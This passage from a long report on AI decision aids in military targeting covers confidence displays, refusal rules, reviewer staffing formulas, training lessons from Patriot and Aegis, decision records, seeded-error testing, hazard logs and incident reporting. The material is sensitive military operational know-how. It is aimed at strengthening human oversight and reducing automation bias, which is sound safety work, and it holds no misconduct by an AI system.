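If designers show a score, it should be easy to see. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) describes a small military test of a map showing targets that software had identified. Users understood the situation better when a label displayed the uncertainty than when they had to hover over a dot to see it.

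The screen should also state what the score measures. "94 percent" could be the chance that an object is a truck, that the truck is a launcher or that a building matches a record in the database.

### Redesigning a target card

A target card is a one-screen summary for the person who approves a strike. In this invented example, a drone photographs a warehouse in 2026, and software matches the building to a 2019 record that lists it as a missile store. Someone corrected the spelling of the street name last month, so the original card shows last month's date.

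| Part of the card | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Missile store | Missile store in 2019; present use unconfirmed |
| Date | Updated last month | Last evidence of missiles: seven years ago |
| Confidence | 94% | 94% that this is the building in the record; no estimate of its present use |
| Sources | Three reports agree | One report from 2019; two later reports copied it |
| Contrary evidence | None shown | 2024 photograph of civilian cars at a new public entrance |
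| Buttons | Approve, Reject | Get new image, Hold, Reject; approval locked |

The card should show the age of the oldest fact the recommendation depends on, which here is the evidence of missiles. A new photograph of the roof can confirm that this is the same building, but it doesn't make the missile evidence any newer. If a record omits when someone last observed the missiles, the card should show "age unknown" and the software should treat the evidence as expired.

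The age limit depends on how quickly buildings change use. Suppose 98 percent of such records were right when analysts wrote them, and 3 percent of the buildings change use each year. After *t* years, the chance that a record is still right is:

0.98 × 0.97^*t*

If a wrong strike is 20 times worse than a miss, the threshold is 95 percent. The chance that the record is right falls below that after about one year and is 79 percent after seven. If only 1 percent of the buildings change use each year, it falls below the threshold after about three years and is 91 percent after seven. Staff can estimate the real rate of change by comparing a sample of old records with recent images.

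Romeo and Conti cite a hiring experiment that gives some support for splitting the confidence score. Of the 93 people who selected job candidates, those who saw one combined score checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse.

The new card has weaknesses too. It shows the 2024 photograph only if someone has linked the photograph to the building. If most cards carry an age warning, staff may start to ignore it, so the warning should appear only when the record's age affects the decision.

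### The effort of accepting and rejecting

Suppose approving a target takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a five-minute form. An analyst who rejects 12 proposals loses an hour, which gives the analyst a reason to approve doubtful ones. Rejection should require only one click and a short reason, and analysts could add further details at the end of the shift.

Approval should require the analyst to identify some evidence besides the aid's output, for example by marking the feature that shows a vehicle is a launcher. A box labelled "I accept responsibility" will probably achieve little. In the job-candidate experiment, telling people that the system could make errors led them to check more, but emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect.

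The effort needed to accept or dismiss an aid's output should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, not on whether the user agrees with the software. If the aid warns that civilians are present, dismissing the warning should take more work than accepting it.

Designers should also make checking easy. Few people in the language-model experiment opened a source, so the card should show the original image rather than link to it. A countdown on the approval screen could do harm. Romeo and Conti cite a 40-person study in which people who had less time to decide after seeing an AI's suggestion were more influenced by it.

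Extra steps can become a burden. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which is about AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and lower performance. Buçinca and colleagues found that their designs most helped people who enjoy hard thinking. Others may complete the steps without thinking, so designers should save the most demanding steps for decisions that could kill someone.

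### When the system should refuse to recommend

If the evidence is too weak, the software should not recommend a strike. It should still show what it has detected and why it made no recommendation, because hiding a possible launcher could cause an error of omission.

The software can't make this decision from its confidence score alone. A rule that blocked scores below 80 percent would not have stopped the experimental Air Force program that was wrongly 90 percent confident. The rules should instead use facts that people can verify. The software should refuse if:

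- the sensor, terrain or type of target differs from those in its tests;
- the evidence has passed its age limit or has no date;
- a claim from a language model has no original document behind it; or
- the unit is operating outside the time, place or context that its commander authorised, a limit that CSET recommends and software could enforce.

The effect of refusals is uncertain because the experiments on explanations and confidence scores tested advice that people could ignore, not advice that software withheld. Analysts might assume that any recommendation the software makes is safe to accept. Testers can check for this in the field by planting errors among the recommendations that pass the rules.

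A named officer should be able to lift the block in an emergency, and the system should record the reason. If officers lift most blocks, either the limits are too strict or staff are under pressure to ignore them.

### Checks that are not independent

Extra reviewers add little if they all rely on the same outdated record, and a formula shows how little. Suppose that in a share *s* of wrong proposals, a common cause of this kind hides the mistake from every reviewer. In the remaining cases, each reviewer independently misses a share *q*. The share of wrong proposals that gets past *n* reviewers is:

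*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*^*n*

If *s* and *q* are both 5 percent, one reviewer misses about 10 percent of the errors, two together miss 5.2 percent and three miss 5.0 percent. Adding more reviewers cannot bring the share below 5 percent. If two reviewers each missed 10 percent and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss about 1 percent.

People can make the same mistakes even if they never see one another's answers, and cases that mislead software often mislead people too. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, when one person correctly disagreed with the AI, a second person working alone rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time.

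A system can count independent sources by giving each original observation an identifier and attaching that identifier to every report or summary that uses the observation. Three reports with the same identifier would then count as one source. This fails if an analyst or a language model rewrites a report and drops the identifier.

A headquarters might also add a second AI system to check the first. Some evidence from legal work suggests that AI can help people check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing whether cases met the requirements for a court to rule against a defendant who hasn't responded. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI on every requirement. Reviewers with AI help followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the help than they lost.

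An AI checker can itself create over-reliance. Suppose a decision aid makes 50 errors in 1,000 proposals, and 30 of them come from an old database that the checker also uses. If the checker misses those 30 and catches 18 of the other 20, 32 errors remain. Human reviewers who catch 80 percent of errors would let about six through, compared with ten without the checker. But if the agreement between the two systems reassures reviewers so much that they catch only half of the remaining errors, 16 get through and the checker has made things worse.

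People may also feel pressure to conform when several systems agree, a risk that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines. Designers can reduce both problems by giving the checker different data and having it show the reviewer any conflicting evidence it finds, without an overall verdict. For the warehouse, the checker could search recent photographs for signs of civilian use and display what it finds beside the 2019 record.

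## Training, staffing and command rules

A well-designed target card is of little use to an analyst who has never seen the software fail, has only three minutes to read the card, or expects a reprimand for delaying a strike. Commanders can change all three conditions through training, staffing and the rules they set.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis do similar work, and both can fire without a human order if their operators allow it. Kahn and colleagues compare them because the Army and Navy used them so differently.

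| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a contact | By hand or automatically | By hand, or with three automatic functions that crews can switch on separately |
| Engaging it | The system ranks threats for operators to engage, or fires by itself unless someone stops it | The same two options |
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify each contact |
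| Training | An Army inquiry criticised its "rote drills" | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment might be faulty |
| What the human was for | Reacting quickly and trusting the system | Making the decision, with the system's help |

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use its automatic mode. Hawley (2017), who worked with the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars* that this mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among aircraft that are easier to confuse with threats. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for manual control. After the war, the Army trusted the automatic mode and then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

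*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) estimated that a US officer could qualify for a Patriot crew in about eight months and an enlisted soldier in about nine. Israeli Patriot officers took at least 31 months to qualify, and US air traffic controllers took 28 to 40. All these totals include time on the job, and the Israeli total also includes a basic officers' course. Israel removed anyone who failed a periodic exam from alert duty.

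A common rule of thumb is that entry-level expertise in complex work takes 5,000 hours of practice. Eight months of full-time work is about 1,400 hours. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that air defenders often called the Army's entry-level crew certificate a "learners permit". Kahn and colleagues give no training times for Aegis crews, so their comparison can't show that the Navy trained people for longer.

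### How far the comparison goes

The two histories are evidence that armed forces can use similar technology in very different ways, but they don't show that the Navy's way is safer. The crew of the *Vincennes* made the decisions themselves and killed 290 civilians, while the Patriot accidents of 2003 killed three airmen. Those totals are a poor measure of risk because nobody has compared how long each system spent near aircraft it should not shoot. The missions also differed, since nearly all the aircraft above the Patriot units were friendly and the *Vincennes* was in the middle of a battle.

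Aegis and Patriot also differ in how they can be automated. Aegis crews can automate identification one function at a time, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence an engagement. Some of what looks like Army culture may therefore result from Patriot's design.

The Navy manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained. Hawley and Mares write that the accident led to more than ten years of Navy research, which concluded that Aegis training should involve whole teams and teach people to adapt to ambiguous situations. The Navy's approach to training may therefore be partly a reaction to the accident.

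The scepticism in the manual also had limits. The manual instructed crews to assume a contact was an enemy if it did not answer the electronic identification query and time was short. A crew that distrusts one piece of equipment is therefore not necessarily slower to fire.

Patriot's record after 2003 is more informative because it can be compared with the same system's earlier record. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. He blamed courses that were still too short and postings that ended before crews became proficient. Training on past accidents may not prepare crews for different ones, and Hawley and Mares warn that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the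 same group because trainees start to recognise it.

### Experiencing failures in training

Seeing an aid fail seems to affect trainees differently from only hearing that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that detected and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

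In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80 percent missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the rates were 22 and 18 percent. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. It is much better for headquarters staff to experience that first failure in training than in an operation.

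But the benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students acted on it, with no difference between the groups. About a fifth of those students had looked up every reading needed to prove it wrong. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found the reverse. Students who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses in training checked its later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch more closely for faults it had missed.

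The percentages are rough because each group had about a dozen people. Still, both experiments suggest that a targeting cell should practise with every kind of failure it may face, including a wrong label, an unlabelled launcher, an out-of-date record and a summary that cites a nonexistent document.

Warnings can make people less likely to follow an AI's mistakes. In three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. They were less likely to follow its mistakes when told that it was wrong 20 percent of the time than when told that it was right 80 percent of the time. A general warning about errors also helped. Even so, people who had the warning and the AI made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

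Failure training could also push people into under-use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that in some, clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the system was performing within its expected range. Instructors should explain why each failure happened and include cases in which the aid is right and the trainee is wrong. They should also show how often each kind of case occurs in service, or trainees may leave the course thinking the aid fails more often than it does.

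### What AI education can and cannot do

A course can teach officers what a base rate is, what a confidence score measures and which images the software handles badly. Many courses may not cover these topics. Shaw, in *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making*, argues that AI modules at Indian military colleges often cover what AI is rather than how it fails, and suggests exercises in which the AI is set up to mislead the trainee.

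Training alone does not remove over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who were given deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower than those who were given only correct ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it left a large problem. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that doctors with AI training scored 7.6 points higher when the screen also showed accuracy ratings for ChatGPT and for each recommendation.

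*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, goes further and concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiment supports this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some students who had experienced failures still missed the next one. But the training was still worthwhile because they missed far fewer failures. The West Point study can't show how much education helps.

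Education also can't replace practice. An analyst who once searched images by hand and now only confirms labels will gradually get worse at searching. Airlines have faced this problem for years. In 2009, ice on an Air France jet caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, a situation automation had made rare, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues report that the accident raised concern about pilots losing skills by depending on automation, but they also blame the confusing number of alerts.

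New analysts may never acquire the skill if software filters the evidence from their first day, because they won't see the raw images from which earlier analysts learned what a launcher looks like. They may also learn the software's mistakes. Vicente and Matute cite their own earlier study, in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it.

Analysts should learn to do the task by hand before they use the aid, and then keep judging some cases without it. A cell that handles 1,000 cases a day and judges one in 20 unaided loses the aid's help on 50 of them, but its analysts stay in practice and it learns how good they still are. Nobody seems to have established how much practice is enough for targeting.

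Working in a team doesn't remove the bias, according to the same literature review. If a colonel opens a meeting with "Maven says it's a launcher", a lieutenant who disagrees has to contradict both the software and the colonel. A commander can reduce this pressure by having everyone write down their judgement before the discussion and letting the most junior person speak first. These habits also need rehearsal, which is a reason to train the cell together.

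### How many reviewers a headquarters needs

If a system proposes 1,000 targets in a day and each takes 30 minutes to check properly, checking them all takes 500 hours. That would occupy about 42 people for a full 12-hour shift.

| Reviewers on 12-hour shifts | Time for each of 1,000 proposals | Proposals they can check at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 30 minutes | About 1,000 |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 480 |
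| 4 | Under 3 minutes | 96 |

Even these figures understate the staff needed, because nobody can check targets for 12 hours without a break. If meals, handovers and other work take a quarter of each shift, the headquarters needs 56 people, and 20 people can check only 360 proposals. A second independent check of every target would double the number of staff.

At half an hour each, reviewing the 5,000 targets a day that Manson reported for Maven would take 2,500 hours, or about 208 people working 12-hour shifts. A cell of 20 working the same shifts would have less than three minutes per target. Many of those targets may never reach a strike list, but someone has to decide which ones do.

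The 30 minutes is an assumption, and in practice the time varies widely, as it did for Israeli analysts. A headquarters can find its own figure by planting errors in a test, giving reviewers different amounts of time and choosing the shortest at which they still catch enough of the errors. The limit on the system then follows:

*R* ≤ *n* × *h* × *u* / *t*

Here *R* is the number of strike recommendations a day, *n* the number of reviewers, *h* the length of a shift in hours, *u* the share of the shift they can spend checking, and *t* the time in hours that one check takes. If 20 reviewers work 12-hour shifts, can spend three-quarters of each shift checking, and take half an hour per check, *R* can't exceed 360.

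Under the command rule, recommendations may not go forward faster than staff can check them. When the queue is full, further recommendations wait in order of urgency, and staff may not shorten checks to clear the backlog. The software should keep showing what it detects, even when staff are too busy to check it.

Staff can save time by rejecting weak proposals quickly. If they dismiss 600 of the 1,000 in two minutes each and give the other 400 the full half hour, the work falls to 220 hours, which 25 people can do with breaks. Quick approvals would also save time but would let through the mistakes that the check is meant to catch. The staff should still review a sample of the quick rejections in case some were real targets.

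A cell also needs spare capacity because proposals arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, an average of four cases are waiting or under review when the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time. At 95 percent, the average is 19.

Training extra reviewers takes time. One air defender interviewed in Defense.info's *Visiting the US Army's "Silent Service"* said that a well-trained Patriot crew takes four to six months to develop and that each battery needs at least three. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) adds that the Army's personnel system makes it hard to keep people in one post long enough to become competent. A commander who wants twice as many targets next week can't double the number of competent reviewers by then unless the headquarters has already trained a reserve.

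### Who may pause the system

Any reviewer who states a doubt about a target should be able to put it on hold until someone resolves the doubt. One named officer on each shift should be able to stop all of the system's strike recommendations. That officer should have to stop them if the queue grows beyond what the staff can review, the same kind of error appears twice, or the supplier changes the model. Someone outside the cell, who has no daily total to meet, should have to approve any restart.

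The pause needs its own control, and everyone should understand what that control does. The launcher standby used in 2003 was an improvised pause, apparently meant to give Patriot commanders a "second look", and ending it caused the shot at the F/A-18. The Army later added a setting, Weapon Safe, that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Ending a pause in a targeting system should likewise return proposals to the queue without releasing any strike. Warnings about incoming missiles or nearby civilians should continue throughout the pause.

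When a reviewer disagrees with the software, the target folder should include the reviewer's answer, the evidence for it and the time, and the approving officer should see all three. An officer who overrules the reviewer should sign the decision and give a reason. A rule requiring such doubts to reach the commander might have helped on the *Vincennes*, where one officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner.

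These measures won't work if reviewers expect to be punished for being slow. Shaw argues that Indian commanders, like analysts, risk less blame by following the AI than by overriding it. After the F/A-18 accident, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. If officers can also expect a reprimand for hesitating, they have no safe choice, and approving quickly will usually attract the least attention.

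A headquarters should promise not to punish reviewers for delay if they take only as long as tests showed a check needs, or if they have recorded what evidence is missing. The promise would not cover someone who left the console. Supervisors should still count the targets that escape during checks, but they should treat the count as evidence that the cell needs more people or a faster source of images. If they hold it against individuals, reviews will get shorter even though the staffing plan still allows 30 minutes.

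### Whether such limits lose wars

An enemy without these limits may strike first. Enemies could also fill the review queue with decoys. Checking takes time, and a moving target may get away before it is finished. A commander with 20 reviewers and 1,000 proposals a day would leave 640 unchecked, and most of those might be genuine targets.

Whether to strike those 640 anyway depends on how accurate the proposals are. Suppose a wrong strike is 20 times worse than a missed target. If 90 percent of the proposals are right, striking all 640 would hit 576 real targets and 64 wrong ones. The wrong strikes would be as bad as missing 1,280 targets, more than twice the gain, so holding back is better. If 98 percent are right, the strikes would hit about 627 real targets and the wrong ones would be only as bad as missing 256, so a strict limit would do more harm than good.

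This supports making an exception to the limit rather than dropping it. A commander could authorise faster approval for one type of target in one area once a recent independent sample shows that the proposals are accurate enough. Legal duties would still apply, and the exception should end when the software, the threshold or the enemy's behaviour changes.

Some defensive systems have to fire before a person can review the target. Hawley, though critical of Patriot, accepts that a mass attack of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who intervene too closely. For such attacks, commanders have to do the checking in advance, by deciding where and when the system may fire by itself and what it must never engage. Strikes on fixed targets such as buildings seldom need this approach, because there is usually time for a person to review them.

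Loose rules can also leave a force unable to use its weapons. After the second Patriot accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so the order effectively put Patriot out of action. Fortunately, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

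## Tracking problems in service

A headquarters that has tested its decision aid, trained its staff and limited the review queue can still have problems six months later. The supplier may have changed the model, the enemy may have new vehicles, and reviewers who have never seen the aid fail may have begun to skim its output. The headquarters needs a record of each decision to notice such changes.

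### What to record

A record should let someone who wasn't there work out, months later, what the aid recommended, what the analyst thought and which of them was right. This invented record is for the warehouse.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Strike; "missile store", 94% match |
| System version | Release 7.2, with the alert threshold and language model in use that day |
| Data and its age | Building record from 2019; drone image two hours old |
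| Judgement before seeing the advice | "Warehouse, use unknown", 09:14 |
| Judgement after | Hold, 09:31 |
| Time spent | 17 minutes, nine of them with the image open |
| Reason | Civilian cars at a new public entrance |
| Outcome | Food distributor, confirmed by a second agency 12 days later |

Software can fill in most of this, so the analyst has to type only the first judgement and the reason. Staff in a busy headquarters will be tempted to drop the first judgement, but nobody can calculate over-reliance or under-use without it.

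The system should also save a copy of what was on the screen. If someone corrects the 2019 record after a strike, an investigator who opens the database will see the corrected version and wonder how anyone could have missed the problem.

The outcome is the hardest field to complete. Damage assessment can show that a building collapsed without showing what was inside, so staff will have to record many outcomes as "unknown". Suppose that, of 1,000 approved strikes, staff confirm 300 as right and ten as wrong, and never learn about the other 690. The error rate is about 3 percent if the known cases are typical, but it could be anything from 1 to 70 percent. The known cases probably aren't typical, since a strike on a family home is more likely to attract reporters than a strike on an empty shed.

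Each record also needs an identifier that stays with the target from first detection through the tasking order to the damage assessment. Otherwise nobody can match a strike to the decision behind it.

### The February 2024 strikes

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. She seems to have meant the whole operation, because she gave a figure of more than 85 strikes, which matches the night's total.

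One strike destroyed a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of AI use at any point in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

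Both statements could be true, although they seem contradictory. If a file has no place to record AI use, an investigator will find no sign of it whether or not the staff used AI. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments, reports that they did not examine the technology used in choosing the target.

In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), the law professor Jessica Dorsey infers that the US military is not keeping records of its targeting assessments. That inference may go too far, because CENTCOM also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm, which suggests that it had some records of both. CENTCOM may have kept the target folder without marking which detections came from software, or the spokesperson may have been unable to search the records.

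No public evidence shows that AI caused al-Rawi's death. The car may have been a correctly identified target, in which case the mistake was failing to notice a bystander. But Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 percent in desert terrain like western Iraq, according to US officials cited in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If a wrong label contributed, CENTCOM had no way to learn from it.

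The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of Maven's image recognition, already provides part of the remedy by putting a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. The disclosure helps only if staff copy it into the target folder and the strike record.

### Indicators and how they mislead

A supervisor with good records can calculate several indicators each week, but all of them can improve while the work gets worse, or the reverse.

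| Indicator | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Recommendations accepted, as a share of all those reviewed | It rises if the aid improves, and also if reviewers stop looking |
| Switch rate | Answers changed to match the aid, as a share of disagreements | It falls if analysts guess what the aid will recommend and enter that first |
| Short reviews | Reviews too brief to take in the evidence, as a share of all reviews | An analyst can leave an image open without watching it |
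| Wrong rejections | Rejected recommendations that proved right, as a share of rejections with a known outcome | Staff may follow up only the rejections they already doubt |
| Finds without the aid | Targets that staff found first, as a share of all new targets | It falls if staff stop searching, and also if the aid gets better at finding targets |
| Known wrong strikes | Strikes confirmed as wrong, as a share of those with a known outcome | It rises when a headquarters starts looking for its mistakes |

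Agreement with the aid is the easiest measure to calculate and to misread. In a hypothetical comparison, two cells each review 1,000 recommendations and accept 98 percent.

| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 17 | 2 |
| Right ones rejected | 3 | 18 |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong ones approved | 3 | 98 |

A supervisor who sees only the agreement rate, meaning how often reviewers accept the aid's recommendations, may not be able to tell two very different cells apart. Cell A has an excellent aid and careful reviewers, while Cell B has a much worse aid and reviewers who reject recommendations more or less at random.

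Breaking an indicator down often reveals more than the average does. If reviewers reject 9 percent of proposals in the first half of a shift and 1 percent in the second, they are probably tired, because there is no reason to expect the aid to become more accurate as the shift goes on. The supervisor should still check whether the second half brought easier cases.

Small changes in the rejection rate may be due to chance. A cell that normally rejects 5 percent of 1,000 proposals a week will usually reject between 36 and 64. A week with only 30 rejections is worth investigating, starting with whether the supplier has updated the software.

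Indicators also lose their value when supervisors use them to judge individuals. If analysts learn that any review under eight minutes counts against them, some will leave the video open for eight minutes without watching it.

### Seeded errors

Seeded errors, the known mistakes that testers plant in a field test, are also useful in service. They give the supervisor a set of wrong recommendations whose number is known in advance, which the agreement rate can't provide. If 40 seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, cell A should catch about 34 of them and cell B about one.

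Catching 34 of 40 is a rate of 85 percent, but a group that size leaves a lot of room for luck. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range. If reviewers catch a share *c* of *n* seeded errors, the limits of the 95 percent range are:

(*c* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

If the cell catches 34 of 40, the range is roughly 71 to 93 percent, so a drop to 30 the next month could easily be chance. With 170 of 200, the range narrows to between 79 and 89 percent.

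The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many errors got through in real work. Cell A rejected 17 recommendations that turned out to be wrong. If reviewers catch 85 percent of errors, there were about 17 ÷ 0.85 = 20 in all, so about three got through. Across the range from 71 to 93 percent, the estimate falls from about seven to about one.

The overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness. If reviewers catch all 30 seeded labeling errors but only four of ten seeded outdated records, the overall rate is still 85 percent. Testers should report the rate for each kind of error separately. They should also include correct recommendations that look odd, to detect under-use. As in the tests before fielding, they should include some unflagged launchers.

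The results are a weak measure of any one analyst's performance. An analyst who catches all four errors in their share of the test could still have a true catch rate as low as 47 percent.

Airport security software tests screeners during ordinary work by inserting a seeded error, a picture of a weapon, into the X-ray image of a real bag, then revealing that it was a test. This is safe because a screener who misses the fake only lets a harmless bag through. The same test would be dangerous in targeting, because a reviewer who missed the seeded error would have approved a strike on a place the testers chose because it is not a lawful target.

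Seeded errors must therefore never enter a live target list, even if someone plans to remove them before a strike. The person due to remove them may be off shift, or another system or an ally may already have copied them. Staff who know that the live list contains fakes may also dismiss a real warning as a test.

Items with seeded errors belong in exercises, or in an isolated copy of the system that replays recorded data and has no connection to the units that fire. A test with 40 seeded errors requires 800 items at a realistic error rate of 5 percent. If each item takes half an hour, the test takes 400 hours, or 20 hours for each of 20 reviewers, so most headquarters would have to spread it over several months.

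For live work, a headquarters can instead have analysts re-examine a random sample of approvals using separate evidence. Even if they find no mistakes in 200 approvals, the true error rate could be about 1.5 percent, which would mean five wrong targets a day at the pace of the Iran war.

### A hazard log

When a headquarters finds a weakness, it needs to record it and assign someone to fix it. A *hazard log* lists the ways a system could cause harm and names a person responsible for each. Engineers have long kept such logs for aircraft and weapons, mostly to record equipment faults. For a decision aid, the log also has to cover what people do with the output. This is an invented entry for outdated target data.

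| Part of the entry | Outdated target data |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The aid recommends striking a building that is no longer military |
| Cause | Nobody rechecks old records, and correcting a spelling gives an old record a new date |
| Likelihood | 6 percent of proposals (12 of 200 in a random sample) |
| Severity | Highest category, because a strike could kill many civilians |
| Existing control | Reviewers check the record; they caught 4 of 10 outdated ones in the last exercise |
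| New control | Approval stays locked until a reviewer adds evidence of the building's use from the past seven days |
| Owner | Head of the target records branch, who can suspend recommendations based on old records |
| Review date | 1 March, or at once if the software changes or an outdated record gets past the new control |

The existing control isn't enough. Of 1,000 proposals, about 60 would rest on outdated records, and reviewers who catch four in ten of those would let 36 through. Because the exercise included only ten outdated records, the true number could be anywhere from 19 to 50. At a cost ratio of 20, the acceptance rule allows errors in at most 5 percent of strikes, and outdated records alone would use up most of that.

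The person responsible for a problem must have the authority to fix it. A junior officer who can only remind reviewers to check dates will record the same reminder at every review, leaving the problem in place until a strike goes wrong. Any new control, such as a requirement for recent evidence, also needs testing, since staff may satisfy it by attaching a recent picture of a building's roof that doesn't show how the building is now used.

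### Near misses

A hazard log contains only the hazards that someone has thought of. Reports of *near misses*, errors caught before they caused harm, can reveal others.

The value of sharing incident reports became clear in civil aviation in 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

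The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976, the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts remove identifying details, then send out warnings and publish the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

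A military version could work much the same way. An analyst who finds that a chatbot has dropped the "possibly" from "possibly centrifuge parts" would report it to an office outside the chain of command. The office would then warn every other unit with the same tool. The US Air Force already has a protected reporting programme for its aircrews, so military discipline doesn't rule out such a system.

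Secrecy makes problems harder to track because the full report on a near miss may name a target or an intelligence source, and few people can read it. The office should therefore share the lesson separately from the details of the case. For example, it could warn users that "the model removes words of doubt when it rewrites notes" without revealing anything about a ship or an intercept. Otherwise, the public and many other users may learn of a near miss only through a leak, as happened with the Chinese ship.

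Blame also discourages reporting. The person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who nearly caused it, and if reporting it could end their career, they have good reason to correct the mistake quietly. A month without reports may therefore reflect fear among staff rather than a safe system.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, while an analyst in a headquarters is usually far from the building they misidentify. People also can't report errors they don't notice, and staff who over-rely on an aid notice few of its errors. Near-miss reports help identify new kinds of failure, but measuring how often reviewers miss errors still requires seeding some deliberately.

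### Whether any armed force keeps a register

No armed force appears to have said publicly that it has a working register of AI incidents. A classified one may exist.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* (2023) reported that the Pentagon had included an "AI Incident Repository" among about 70 items in a new responsible-AI toolkit, but that staff could not yet use it. There is no public sign that it ever opened. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (June 2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, said that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents.

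The alert describes a proposal for the annual defence bill that would create a Pentagon programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents. The proposal also appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*. Its definition of an incident includes events in which an AI system "could foreseeably cause unintended harm", so it would cover many near misses. Under the proposal, a report made in good faith would not by itself lead to "adverse contract action". That might reassure a contractor, but a sergeant would need an equally firm assurance that reporting would not harm their chances of promotion.

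Two Senate bills show how easily a register could leave out over-reliance. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require logs and record retention for AI that supports lethal targeting. But its list of reportable incidents mostly concerns stolen models, tampering and dangerous model behaviour. An analyst's mistake in accepting a wrong label would probably not be reportable unless the defence secretary chose to include such mistakes. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) describes another bill, which would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Contractors may know when a model fails a test, but they often can't see how a headquarters uses the model's answers.

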